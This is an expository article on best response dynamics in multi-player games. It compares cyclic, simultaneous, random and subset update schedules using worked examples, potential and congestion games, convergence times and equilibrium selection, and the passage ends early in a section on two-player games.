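# Best response dynamics with clockwise and simultaneous updating in multi-player games

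## What best response dynamics are and what an update schedule is

Best response dynamics is a process in game theory in which players repeatedly revise their choices, each switching to the action with the highest payoff against what the others last did. Players do not predict how others will react or consider earlier play. Once play reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone, it stays there. Economists use the process as a simple account of how people or firms could reach an equilibrium that nobody has computed for them. Computer scientists encounter it in systems without central control. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2009) applies it to routers that choose paths across the Internet and to logic gates in a circuit.

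This description leaves open who revises and when, which the update schedule determines. Players might take turns in a fixed rotation, one randomly chosen player might revise at each step, or all players might revise at once. In the same game, from the same starting point, one schedule can bring play to equilibrium in a single step while another keeps it cycling forever. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, call the order of play "a crucial determinant" of whether the process converges.

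### Games, environments and best responses

A finite game has n players, each with a finite set of actions. An action profile lists one action for each player. A game with three players and two actions each has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles. In the profile (1,2,1), players 1 and 3 play action 1 and player 2 plays action 2. Each player i has a payoff function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every profile.

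The environment of player i, written a₋ᵢ, is the list of actions chosen by all the other players. The best response bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is the action that maximises player i's payoff uᵢ while a₋ᵢ stays fixed. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile a in which every player is playing a best response, so aᵢ = bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every i. "Pure" means that players choose definite actions and do not randomise.

Most work on the subject assumes that best responses are unique, which holds whenever no player's payoffs tie. With ties, a player can switch between two equally good actions without gaining or losing anything, even at an equilibrium. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, therefore distinguishes moves that strictly improve a payoff from moves between equally good replies, a distinction that disappears when best responses are unique. If moves between equally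 good replies are allowed, players can leave any equilibrium except one in which every player strictly prefers their current action.

Best response dynamics depend only on which action is best against each combination of the other players' actions, not on the size of the payoffs. A table of best responses is therefore enough to follow play. Every such table belongs to some game. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, construct one by giving each player a payoff of 1 for the listed response and 0 for any other action.

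Here is a table for three players with two actions each, modelled on an example by Heinrich and colleagues.

| Player | Best response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, if players 2 and 3 play (2,1) |
| 2 | 2 | 1, if players 1 and 3 play (2,2) |
| 3 | 1 | 2, if players 1 and 2 play (2,2) |

When player 1 plays action 1, player 2's best response is always 2 and player 3's is always 1. When player 1 plays action 2, player 2 does best by choosing a different number from player 3, and player 3 does best by choosing the same number as player 2. Players 2 and 3 are then playing matching pennies, in which one of them always has a reason to switch. Player 1 prefers action 1 only when players 2 and 3 play (2,1).

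The profile (1,2,1) is an equilibrium. Player 1's best response to (2,1) is 1, player 2's best response to (1,1) is 2, and player 3's best response to (1,2) is 1. The next table shows that there are no other equilibria.

### The best-response graph

In the best-response graph, each point is an action profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in only one player's action and the change takes that player to a best response. An equilibrium is a point with no outgoing arrows, called a sink in graph theory.

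For the game above, the graph is a cube with eight corners and an arrow along each of its twelve edges. The table lists the arrows by the player who moves, and the last column gives the fewest switches needed to reach the equilibrium.

| Profile | Player 1 moves to | Player 2 moves to | Player 3 moves to | Fewest switches to (1,2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | (2,1,1) | (1,2,1) | stays | 1 |
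| (1,1,2) | (2,1,2) | (1,2,2) | (1,1,1) | 2 |
| (1,2,1) | stays | stays | stays | 0 |
| (1,2,2) | (2,2,2) | stays | (1,2,1) | 1 |
| (2,1,1) | stays | (2,2,1) | stays | 2 |
| (2,1,2) | stays | stays | (2,1,1) | 3 |
| (2,2,1) | (1,2,1) | stays | (2,2,2) | 1 |
| (2,2,2) | stays | (2,1,2) | stays | 4 |

The four profiles in which player 1 plays action 2 form a ring, (2,1,1) → (2,2,1) → (2,2,2) → (2,1,2) → (2,1,1). Players 2 and 3 alternate moves around it. The only arrow leaving the ring is player 1's at (2,2,1).

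### Update schedules

In its general form an update schedule is a sequence S(1), S(2), S(3), … of non-empty sets of players. At step t the players in S(t) switch together, each to a best response against the profile that stood after step t − 1, and everybody else stays put. If a(t) is the profile after step t, then

aᵢ(t) = bᵢ(a₋ᵢ(t − 1)) if player i is in S(t), and aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t − 1) if not.

Jaggard and colleagues take this definition from distributed computing, where no one controls when machines act and a designer has to plan for the worst possible timing. Game theorists have mostly studied special cases of it.

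In a fixed cyclic order, each set contains one player, and the players move in a repeating sequence, from player 1 at step 1 and player 2 at step 2 through to player n, after whom player 1 moves again. Other names for this are clockwise, clockwork and round-robin play. Three players have two possible cyclic orders, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2, and any of the three can move first, so there are six such schedules.

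Under a random turn order, one player moves at each step, and each player has a 1/n chance of being chosen, regardless of what happened before. Under simultaneous updating, all n players move at every step. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, point out a practical advantage of simultaneous updating, which is that players don't need to coordinate on an order as they do when taking turns. Under a subset schedule, a chosen group moves together at each step, for example players 2 and 3 first, then player 1, then players 2 and 3 again.

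On all these schedules, a player's turn can come when that player is already playing a best response. The step then passes without any change, but it shifts the timing of all later turns. This can decide the outcome, as the worked game will show.

Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, study a related device called a scheduler. It uses the history of play to select one player who is not playing a best response, so no turn is wasted on a player who already is. Unlike a rotation or a lottery, a scheduler requires information about which players are not playing a best response.

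Fairness is a common condition on schedules in the literature. Jaggard and colleagues call a schedule fair if every player gets infinitely many turns, and r-fair if every player gets at least one turn in any r consecutive steps. A fixed cyclic order of n players is n-fair, and simultaneous updating is 1-fair. A random turn order is fair with probability 1, but it is not r-fair for any r, because there is no limit on how long a player can wait for a turn.

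### Where play can end

Once play reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, it stays there under every schedule. Each player's best response is the action they have already chosen, so no one changes action, whichever set S(t) of players updates. The schedule can still affect whether play reaches an equilibrium.

The converse requires fairness. If every player keeps getting turns and the profile never changes again, then each player must be playing a best response, so the profile is an equilibrium. If some player never gets a turn, play can stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Suppose that in the worked game only players 1 and 3 ever move, starting from (1,1,1). Player 1 switches to 2, and then both are playing best responses. Play stays at (2,1,1) forever, although player 2 would gain by switching.

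Under a schedule that repeats, such as a rotation or simultaneous updating, play either settles at an equilibrium or enters a best-response cycle and never leaves it. Suppose the schedule starts over after p steps and gives every player a turn within them. The current profile and the position in the schedule together determine all later play. The number of such pairs is the number of profiles times p, which is finite, so some pair must recur, and play then repeats the same stretch forever. If nobody changes their action during that stretch, the profile is an equilibrium; otherwise, play is in a best-response cycle. In the worked game under a rotation there are 8 × 3 = 24 pairs, so one must recur within 24 steps.

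Under simultaneous updating, play has settled if the same profile occurs twice in a row, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note, because every player had the chance to move and none did. Under clockwise updating, a repeated profile may only mean that the one player whose turn it was had no reason to move. Heinrich and colleagues compare profiles one full round apart. Each player has only one turn per round and cannot switch and switch back, so an unchanged profile proves that nobody moved. If the profile first recurs after k rounds, with k larger than 1, play is in a cycle of nk steps.

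This argument does not apply when the turn order is random. The same profile can come up twice with different players drawn to move next, so a repeated profile does not determine how play continues.

### One game under nine schedules

The next table starts the worked game at (1,1,1) and follows it for six steps under nine schedules. Braces mark players who move together.

| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Outcome |
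|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (2,2,2) | (2,2,2) | (2,1,2) | (2,1,1) | six-step cycle |
| 2, 3, 1 | (1,2,1) | – | – | – | – | – | equilibrium at step 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | (1,1,1) | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (2,2,2) | (2,2,2) | (2,1,2) | six-step cycle |
| 1, 3, 2 | (2,1,1) | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (1,2,1) | – | – | equilibrium at step 4 |
| {1,2,3} | (2,2,1) | (1,2,2) | (2,2,1) | (1,2,2) | (2,2,1) | (1,2,2) | two-step cycle |
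| {2,3}, 1 | (1,2,1) | – | – | – | – | – | equilibrium at step 1 |
| {1,3}, 2 | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (1,2,2) | (1,2,2) | (2,2,1) | (2,2,1) | four-step cycle |
| {1,2}, 3 | (2,2,1) | (2,2,2) | (2,1,2) | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (2,2,2) | four-step cycle |
| Random turns | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | equilibrium with probability 1 |

Under the order 1-2-3, player 1 first switches to action 2, which starts the game of matching pennies between the other two, and player 2 then moves play to (2,2,1). This is the only profile in the cycle from which play can leave it, and only player 1 can make that move, by switching to action 1 and reaching the equilibrium (1,2,1). But player 3 updates at step 3 and also gains by switching, which moves play to (2,2,2). At step 4, player 1's best response to the others' actions (2,2) is to stay with action 2. Player 1's next turn comes three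 steps later at (2,1,1), where switching again gains nothing. All of player 1's later turns come at one of these two profiles, so the cycle continues forever.

The order 1-3-2 goes through the same players in the opposite direction. Player 3 moves at (2,1,1) but is already playing a best response, so play stays there. Player 2 then moves play to (2,2,1), and player 1, who is next, takes the exit.

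The two rotations give different results because a different player moves after player 2, and the start at (1,1,1) has little to do with it. Play going round the ring reaches (2,2,1) only through a move by player 2, and it then goes on to the equilibrium if player 1 moves next. Player 1 does move next in the rotation 1-3-2, which reaches the equilibrium from all eight profiles in at most seven steps when player 1 opens. In 1-2-3, player 3 moves next. When player 1 opens that rotation, it reaches the equilibrium only if play starts there or at (2,2,1).

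Which player moves first can also matter. If the players move in the repeating order 1-2-3 but player 2 starts, play goes from (1,1,1) to the equilibrium immediately. If player 3 starts, the first turn changes nothing, and play then follows the same cycle as before, one step later.

Simultaneous updating also fails to reach the equilibrium, but for a different reason. At (2,2,1) player 1 does switch to action 1, which alone would lead to the equilibrium (1,2,1). But player 3, responding to the same profile, switches to action 2 in the same step, so play moves to (1,2,2). From there player 3 could reach the equilibrium by switching back alone, but player 1 switches back at the same time. Under this schedule, play ends at the equilibrium only if it starts there.

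Both steps of this two-step cycle run diagonally across the cube, between profiles that no arrow connects. This can happen when several players switch at once, because each arrow in the best-response graph represents a switch by a single player. Results about the graph therefore do not apply to simultaneous play without further argument.

The three subset schedules in the table show that the number of players who move together is a poor guide to whether play reaches the equilibrium. In each schedule, two players move together and then the third moves alone. When players 2 and 3 move together, play reaches the equilibrium at once, because their best responses are both equilibrium actions while player 1 still plays action 1. When players 1 and 3 move together, they overshoot as they do under simultaneous updating, and player 2's turns in between do not help. When players 1 and 2 move together,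 player 1 gets turns only at (2,2,2) and (2,1,1), and so misses the chance to leave the cycle, as in the order 1-2-3.

When turns are random, drawing player 2 at (2,2,1) changes nothing, so the next profile depends on whether player 1 or player 3 is drawn first, each with probability ½. If it is player 1, play reaches the equilibrium. If it is player 3, play goes around the ring and returns to (2,2,1) after three more moves, each by a particular player who will eventually be drawn. The probability that player 3 is drawn before player 1 on k consecutive visits to (2,2,1) is (½)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Play therefore reaches the equilibrium with probability 1, although no fixed number of steps guarantees it.

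Let T be the expected number of steps from (2,2,1) until play ends. It takes 1½ steps on average until player 1 or player 3 is chosen, with equal probability. If it is player 1, play ends. If it is player 3, three more moves follow, each after an average wait of 3 steps, and the expected time is then T again. So T = 1½ + ½(9 + T), which gives T = 12. From (1,1,1), players 1 and 2 can both move, and one of them is chosen after 1½ steps on average. Play ends if it is player 2, but with probability ½ it is player 1, and play moves to (2,1,1). From there it takes an average of 3 steps to reach (2,2,1) and 12 more to end. The expected total from (1,1,1) is therefore 1½ + ½ × 15 = 9 steps.

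A scheduler of the kind that Apt and Simon describe can do better or just as badly, depending on how it chooses players. One such scheduler goes down a fixed list and picks the first player who is dissatisfied. With the list 1, 2, 3, it picks player 1 at (2,2,1), whose move takes play off the ring, and play ends at the equilibrium from every start. With the list 3, 2, 1, it picks player 3 at that point instead, and play on the ring stays there.

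A cycle with an exit also appears in models of real networks. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) describes three network nodes that send traffic to the same destination, either directly or through a neighbour. Node 1 most prefers to send through node 3 when node 3 sends through node 2. Its second choice is direct delivery, and its last is sending through node 3 when node 3 delivers directly. Nodes 2 and 3 have matching preferences, with node 2 routing through node 1 and node 3 through node 2. The only equilibrium is for all three to deliver directly. Yet there is a cycle of six best responses in which each node in turn reroutes and so spoils another node's route, and a temporary link failure can be enough to start it. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that the network will still settle with probability 1 if each node always has some positive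 chance of being the next to act.

### Potential games and weakly acyclic games

Whether a schedule can go wrong depends on the shape of the best-response graph, and two classes of games mark out the main possibilities.

A potential game has a single function on profiles, called the potential, that rises whenever one player's switch raises that player's payoff. When players move one at a time, each switch raises the potential, so play cannot return to a profile it has left. In a finite potential game, play must therefore reach an equilibrium as long as everybody keeps getting turns. The worked game has no potential, because the function would have to rise on each of the four moves round the ring and still return to its starting value.

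A weakly acyclic game need only have, from every profile, some path of single-player best responses that leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. The worked game is weakly acyclic, since the last column of the arrow table gives a distance to the nearest equilibrium for every profile. Milchtaich shows that the negative of this distance can substitute for a potential. This function, called a weak potential, rises along at least one arrow out of every profile that is not an equilibrium, whereas a true potential rises along all of them. Around the ring from (2,2,2), the weak potential takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1, and then either rises to 0 at the equilibrium or falls back to −4.

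If a game is not weakly acyclic, there is some starting profile from which no order of single moves ends in an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three players and three actions each. The game has an equilibrium, but play can enter a set of non-equilibrium profiles that it cannot leave through best responses, even if players take turns at random.

Many authors define weak acyclicity by better responses, meaning any switch that raises the mover's payoff. A game can be weakly acyclic under better responses but not under best responses. Fabrikant and colleagues show this with matching pennies plus a third action X for both players. At one point in the matching-pennies cycle, the row player gets 0 and could switch to X for a payoff of 1. The column player would then switch to X too, and both would get 3 at an equilibrium. But switching to the other side of the penny gives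 the row player 2, so players who always choose a best response never leave the cycle.

### Drawing a game at random

The worked game proves that the schedule can matter, but not how often it does. To measure how often, researchers generate random games. They fix the number of players and actions, then draw each player's payoff at each profile independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. In each environment, each of the player's actions is equally likely to be the best response, independently of all other environments, so every possible table of best responses is equally likely. With three players and two actions each, there are four environments per player and hence 2¹² = 4,096 tables, one of which is the worked game's. The probability that play converges in a random game is therefore the share of all combinations of table and starting profile for which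 it converges.

A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if every player's action in it is a best response to the others' actions. If the players in a random game have m₁, m₂, …, mₙ actions, each profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(m₁m₂…mₙ). There are m₁m₂…mₙ profiles, so the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is exactly one, however large the game. But some games have several equilibria and others have none. Heinrich and colleagues cite earlier work by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini showing that in large games the probability of at least one equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, so best response dynamics cannot converge to an equilibrium in a larger share of large random games under any update schedule.

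Such results measure a game's size by q, the smallest number of environments that any player can face. It equals the product of all the players' action counts divided by the largest of them. If three players have 2, 3 and 5 actions, q is 30/5 = 6, and in the worked game it is 8/2 = 4. q grows without limit if the number of players does, or if the action counts of at least two players do. If only one player's action count grows, q stays bounded, because that player still faces the same number of environments. As q increases, cyclic play fails in a larger share of all games.

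Researchers can also draw games at random from a particular class. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues generate a random potential game by drawing one number for each profile, the value of the potential, and using it as every player's payoff. The profile with the highest number is an equilibrium, so such a game always has one.

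## Taking turns in potential games

When players take turns in a finite potential game, every switch raises the potential. No profile can therefore repeat, so a game with M profiles allows at most M − 1 switches. Play reaches an equilibrium even if some players stop getting turns, as long as no player who could gain by switching waits forever for a turn.

This condition is enough because the profile after the last switch must be an equilibrium. The profile no longer changes, so any player dissatisfied with it would still be dissatisfied at their next turn and would switch. Since no more switches occur, every player must be satisfied.

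Apt and Simon's schedulers always succeed in these games, whichever dissatisfied player they select at each step, because the selected player always switches and only finitely many switches can occur.

### Rosenthal's congestion game

The best-known potential games are congestion games, for which Robert Rosenthal found a potential in 1973. In the general form, described in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik, 2011), each player chooses which of a set of resources, such as roads, to use. The delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they use. Players want low costs, so a best response minimises cost, and the potential falls instead of rising.

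Let nₑ be the number of players using resource e in profile a, and let fₑ(k) be the delay on e when k players use it. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ(a) = Σₑ [fₑ(1) + fₑ(2) + … + fₑ(nₑ)].

A player who leaves resource e removes the last term in its bracket, fₑ(nₑ), which was that player's delay. Joining another resource adds one term to that resource's bracket, the player's new delay. Φ therefore changes by the same amount as the mover's own cost. The move also changes other players' costs, but Φ does not include those changes, so it differs from the total cost.

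Suppose three drivers each choose road A or road B. If k drivers choose a road, the delay is 2k on A and k + 1 on B.

| Drivers on A | Delay on A | Delay on B | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | – | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 4 | 9 | 12 |

All three drivers start on A. The first moves to B, which cuts their delay from 6 to 2, and the potential falls by the same 4, from 12 to 8. The second also moves, which cuts their delay from 4 to 3, and the potential falls by 1. The third stays, because moving would raise their delay from 2 to 4. Neither driver on B wants to return to A, where the delay would be 4, so this is an equilibrium. The argument only works if the drivers move one at a time. If all three left A together, they would each face a delay of 4 on B and all go back at the next step.

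### Weaker kinds of potential

Rosenthal's function changes by exactly the mover's gain, which is more than the convergence proof requires. *Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2014) compares the weaker definitions that followed. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the first three kinds of potential in the table in 1996, Mark Voorneveld the fourth in 2000, and Kukushkin the fifth in 2004.

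| Kind of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The potential changes by as much as the mover's payoff |
| Ordinal | The potential rises if, and only if, the mover's payoff rises |
| Generalised ordinal | The potential rises whenever the mover's payoff rises |
| Best-response | In every environment, the actions with the highest potential are the player's best responses |
| Cournot | Every switch by a dissatisfied player to a best response leads upwards |

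Suppose driver 1 above cares twice as much about delay as the others. Nobody's preferences between the roads change, so Rosenthal's function, with its sign reversed, is still an ordinal potential, but the game no longer has an exact potential. Let drivers 1 and 2 move from A to B in that order and then back in the same order, while driver 3 stays on A. Their costs change by −8, −1, +2 and +4. An exact potential would have to change by the same amounts and return to its starting value, so the changes would have to add up to zero, but they add up to −3.

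Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only where a player is indifferent between two actions. When the player switches between them, an ordinal potential must stay the same, but a generalised ordinal potential may change. Kukushkin describes the generalised kind as more relevant to convergence. A finite game has a generalised ordinal potential exactly when every sequence of improving switches ends, whether or not the players choose best responses.

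Boucher (2017), in *Selecting Equilibria using Best-Response Dynamics*, concludes that there is little hope of convergence in games without a generalised ordinal potential. This is too strong, because best responders make only some of the switches that would improve their payoffs. A counterexample is matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 2 and an added action X that gives its player 3 whatever the other does. Players who accept any improvement can cycle through the heads and tails outcomes forever, so no generalised ordinal potential exists. Best responders choose X at their first turn, so play converges once both have moved.

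The proof can therefore fail only if the game has a cycle of best responses. In 1996, Igal Milchtaich named the absence of such cycles the "finite best response property", and Kukushkin notes that a finite game has this property exactly when it has a Cournot potential. If best responses are unique, such a game also has a best-response potential, because in any environment every other action has an arrow to the best response, which therefore has the highest potential. With ties, a game can have a Cournot potential but no best-response potential.

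Switches to best responses can cycle in some familiar games, such as games of perfect information, in which players act in sequence and see all earlier moves (Milchtaich, 2017). These games are nevertheless always weakly acyclic.

### How long play takes

The bound of M − 1 switches grows exponentially with the number of players, and in some games play does take exponentially long. Fanelli and colleagues review the known limits for congestion games. In some of these games, even with linear delays, every sequence of improving switches from certain starting profiles takes exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, whatever the order of turns. Finding an equilibrium by any method is also PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of searches for a solution that no small change improves. Finding an approximate equilibrium is, in general, PLS-complete too.

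In other games, the order of moves affects how quickly play ends. In a job scheduling game, each of n players is a job that chooses one of several identical machines and wants the total load on its machine to be low. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, 2020) collects earlier results on these games. Play ends within n steps if the heaviest dissatisfied job always moves next, but can take exponentially many steps if the lightest one does. It takes at most on the order of n² steps if the jobs move in first-in, first-out order, and the same bound holds on average if the order is random.

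Stéphane Durand and Bruno Gaujal worked out the time for the fixed cyclic order in 2016. In the worst case, n players with m actions each need exactly n·mⁿ⁻¹ turns, including those that confirm the equilibrium. This is an upper limit because there are only that many pairs of a player and an environment that the player can face, and no pair can repeat before play settles. If a player had a turn in the same environment twice, play would be at the same profile after both turns. Any switch in between would have raised the potential, so everyone else must have had a turn without switching, which means that play had already settled.

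Three players with two actions each can take all 3 × 2² = 12 turns. This happens, for example, when the profiles (1,1,1), (2,1,1), (2,2,1), (1,2,1), (1,2,2), (1,1,2) and (2,1,2) have potentials 1 to 7, in that order, and (2,2,2) has potential 0. Starting from (1,1,1), players moving in the order 1-2-3 pass through all seven profiles. They switch actions at turns 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. At turns 11 and 12, players 2 and 3 keep their actions, which confirms that (2,1,2) is an equilibrium.

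Average play is far quicker. Durand and Gaujal used the same random potential games as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, with an independent random potential for each profile. They found that the expected number of turns under the cyclic order is

e^γ·n + o(n) ≈ 1.78n,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and o(n) is an error that becomes negligible relative to n. The last n − 1 turns only confirm the equilibrium, so play reaches it after about 0.78n turns, before every player has moved once. Few of those turns are real switches. Their expected number is log n plus a constant of at most 1.78, so 100 players make fewer than seven switches on average.

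The derivation of the formula treats every profile a player considers as one that has not come up before. Let v be the probability that a player taking a first turn at the current profile has no better action. If the potentials are uniform between 0 and 1 and the current one is y, then v = yᵐ⁻¹, because all m − 1 alternatives must be below y. After a switch, the new v is uniform between the old v and 1, so the problem no longer depends on the number of actions.

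Let T(v) be the expected number of further turns just after a switch. The next player certainly gets a turn, the one after that gets a turn at the same profile with probability v, the one after that with probability v², and so on up to n − 1 players. Each such turn counts as one and may lead to a new profile, so

T(v) = (1 + v + … + vⁿ⁻²) · (1 + ∫ᵥ¹ T(w) dw).

The solution is

T(v) = (1 + v + … + vⁿ⁻²) · exp[(1 − v) + (1 − v²)/2 + … + (1 − vⁿ⁻¹)/(n − 1)].

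For large n and any v below 1, the first factor is close to 1/(1 − v) and the second to e^γ·n·(1 − v), so their product is close to e^γ·n. In the real game, players sometimes compare profiles that others have already considered, but Durand and Gaujal proved that the effect of these repeats on the expected time vanishes as n grows.

The same model explains why the cyclic order is fastest. A turn is wasted if the player has already had one at the current profile and stayed. In the cyclic order, nobody gets a second turn at a profile until everyone else has had one. Durand and Gaujal proved that no other rule for choosing the next player, even one that uses the whole history of play, has a lower expected time, except by an amount that tends to zero as n grows.

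A random turn order wastes many turns in this way. In *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, Durand, Garin and Gaujal (2018) give each player a clock that rings at random times and find that play needs at least n log n turns on average. For 100 players that is about 460 turns, against 178 in the cyclic order. Both figures include the turns needed to confirm the equilibrium, which takes especially long with random turns because the last few players can wait a long time to be drawn.

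With random clocks, nobody has to coordinate the order of turns, but two players' turns can overlap if working out a best response takes time. One player then responds to a profile that another is about to change, and the potential may fall. Durand and colleagues prove that play still reaches an equilibrium with probability 1, because a long enough run of turns without overlaps eventually occurs. With faster clocks, players spend less time waiting, but more turns overlap. In their simulations with up to 250 players, play reached an equilibrium fastest when about 78 per cent of turns overlapped. If each best response takes time δ, a well-chosen clock rate keeps the average time to equilibrium between δ·n log n / log log n and about 1.78 times that for large n, according to *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games*.

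These averages are of little use for understanding congestion games with exponentially long paths, since a random potential lacks the structure of those games. Games with a random potential also have many equilibria. A profile is an equilibrium if its potential is higher than that of all (m − 1)n profiles reachable by one player switching actions, which happens with probability 1/((m − 1)n + 1). With ten players and two actions each, an average of about 93 of the 1,024 profiles are equilibria, compared with an average of one in a game with independent payoffs.

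### Which equilibrium play reaches

When a potential game has several equilibria, the order of turns helps determine which one the players reach. The game with three drivers has three equilibria, which differ in which driver is alone on road A. If everyone starts on A, the last driver to get a turn stays there and has a delay of 2, while the other two each have a delay of 3.

Boucher uses this dependence to choose between equilibria in economic models that have more than one. His procedure draws a starting profile and one of the n! player orders at random, then repeats that order until a full round passes without a switch. For each order, an equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting profiles from which play ends there. The probability of selecting an equilibrium is the total size of its basins over all orders, divided by n! times the number of profiles.

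In his two-player example, each player chooses 0 or 1. Action 0 gives a payoff of 0. Action 1 gives player i a payoff of θ − εᵢ if the other player also chooses 1, and −εᵢ otherwise. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both between 0 and θ, (0,0) and (1,1) are equilibria. From (1,0), play goes to (0,0) if player 1 moves first and to (1,1) if player 2 does, because the first mover copies the other. Four of the eight combinations of starting profile and order lead to each equilibrium, so each equilibrium has probability ½.

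Boucher points out that if the costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, his procedure gives (1,1) the same probability, θ²/2, as a rule that always selects the equilibrium with the highest potential. But the two rules agree only on average over the costs. If θ is 1 and both costs are 0.1, both players get 0.9 at (1,1) and nothing at (0,0), and (1,1) has the higher potential. The procedure still picks (0,0) half the time, because best responses depend only on which action is better, not on how much better.

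In this example, the order of moves can change which equilibrium a given starting profile leads to, but even if player 1 always moves first, two of the four starting profiles lead to each equilibrium. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) calculates the average size of an equilibrium's basin, the set of starting profiles that lead to it, for two-player potential games in general.

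Noise can make selection less dependent on the starting profile, though which profiles are selected depends on the kind of potential. In the logit-response dynamics, players usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lower their payoff more are rarer. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) prove in *The logit-response dynamics* that play converges to the set of Nash equilibria in games with a best-response potential. In games without an exact potential, however, the dynamics can fail to select the profiles with the highest potential.

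### What the outcome costs

The players' total cost is much higher in some equilibria than in others. Feldman and colleagues measure how much of this difference is due to the order in which players move. They consider rules that pick the next player from those who are dissatisfied. For each starting point, they compare the total cost of the worst equilibrium a rule can reach with that of the best equilibrium any order could reach. The rule's inefficiency is the largest ratio of these two costs over all starting points. It is at least 1 and at most the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost.

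The ratio can be large when players share costs. In a game adapted from one of their examples, ten players choose between three links with fixed costs of 100, 99 and 10, which the users of each link split equally. One player starts on the link that costs 100, nine start on the one that costs 99 and pay 11 each, and the cheap link is empty. If the lone player moves first, joining the nine costs 9.90 and opening the cheap link costs 10, so the player joins the nine. All ten now pay 9.90, nobody wants to leave, and the total is 99. If one of the nine moves first, that player opens the cheap link to pay 10 instead of 11. Everyone else then follows, and the total is 10.

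The first move determines the outcome in this example, and Feldman and colleagues prove that this is always true when all players have the same routes to choose from. The first mover switches to the best available route, which then becomes cheaper for others to join. Their Min-Path rule, which picks the dissatisfied player whose best response is the route with the lowest total cost, is therefore optimal. The Max-Cost rule, which picks the dissatisfied player who pays most, can lead to an outcome n times worse than necessary. In the example, Max-Cost picks the lone player, while a random turn order picks that player first with probability 1/10, giving an expected total cost of 18.90.

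When players have different starting points and destinations, good orders are harder to find. Even on a chain of m segments with parallel links, Min-Path can be worse than the best order by a factor that grows like m if all players start at the same place, and like 2ᵐ if they do not. When all players start at the same place, a program can compute the best order quickly by working through the segments from the end. For general networks, Feldman and colleagues prove that finding an order that avoids a loss proportional to n is NP-hard. In their construction, two players reach the low-cost outcome only if the links already in use when they move have a total cost of exactly 1. Finding the right order then means finding numbers in a list that add up to exactly half its sum, which is a standard hard problem.

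The order matters less in job scheduling, where social cost is the load on the busiest machine. The price of anarchy with m machines is 2m/(m + 1), so even the worst order leads to less than twice the optimal cost. But no rule that compares players only by their own situation, such as the length of their job and the loads on the machines, can guarantee a better ratio.

These comparisons are all between equilibria, which play may take exponentially long to reach. Fanelli and colleagues ask how soon total cost becomes reasonable, even if play has not reached an equilibrium. They study congestion games with linear delays, in which the total cost of any equilibrium is at most 2½ times the optimum. Suppose that in each block of T turns, every player moves at least once and at most β times. With n players, total cost after T⌈log log n⌉ turns is at most a constant times β times the optimum. In a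 fixed cyclic order, T is n and β is 1, so reaching this bound takes ⌈log log n⌉ rounds, which is 5 for a million players with logarithms to base 2.

The proof relies on the fact that every player could always choose the action they would take in the optimal profile, so a best response never costs more than that. For each block, let r be the sum of what those optimal actions would have cost the players just before their last moves, divided by the optimal total cost. The total cost at the end of the block is at most 2r times the optimum. From one block to the next, r changes to at most

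2√(2r) + 4β + 1.

With β = 1, an initial r of one million falls below 2,900 after one more round, then to about 156, 40 and 23. Because of these repeated square roots, log log n blocks are enough.

Giving every player regular turns does not guarantee a low total cost if some players get many more turns than others. Fanelli and colleagues construct games in which the cost stays at almost β times the optimum even after exponentially many turns. In these games, about n^(1/4) players make √n moves in each block while everyone else makes one. If all players have the same set of actions, however, total cost comes within a constant factor of the optimum after T⌈log log n⌉ turns for any β.

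## Two players: alternating and simultaneous moves

With two players, each player's environment is just the other player's current action. Each player's best response to each of the other's actions therefore determines all of play. This structure is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how often alternating play reaches an equilibrium, and work out where simultaneous play ends from where alternating play ends.

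### Random turns follow the alternating path

After taking a turn, a player is playing a best response until the other player switches. If a random draw picks the same player again, nothing changes, so only the other player can make the next switch. Random turns therefore go through the same profiles in the same order as alternation with the same first mover. They take about twice as long, because it takes two draws on average for the turn to pass to the other player.

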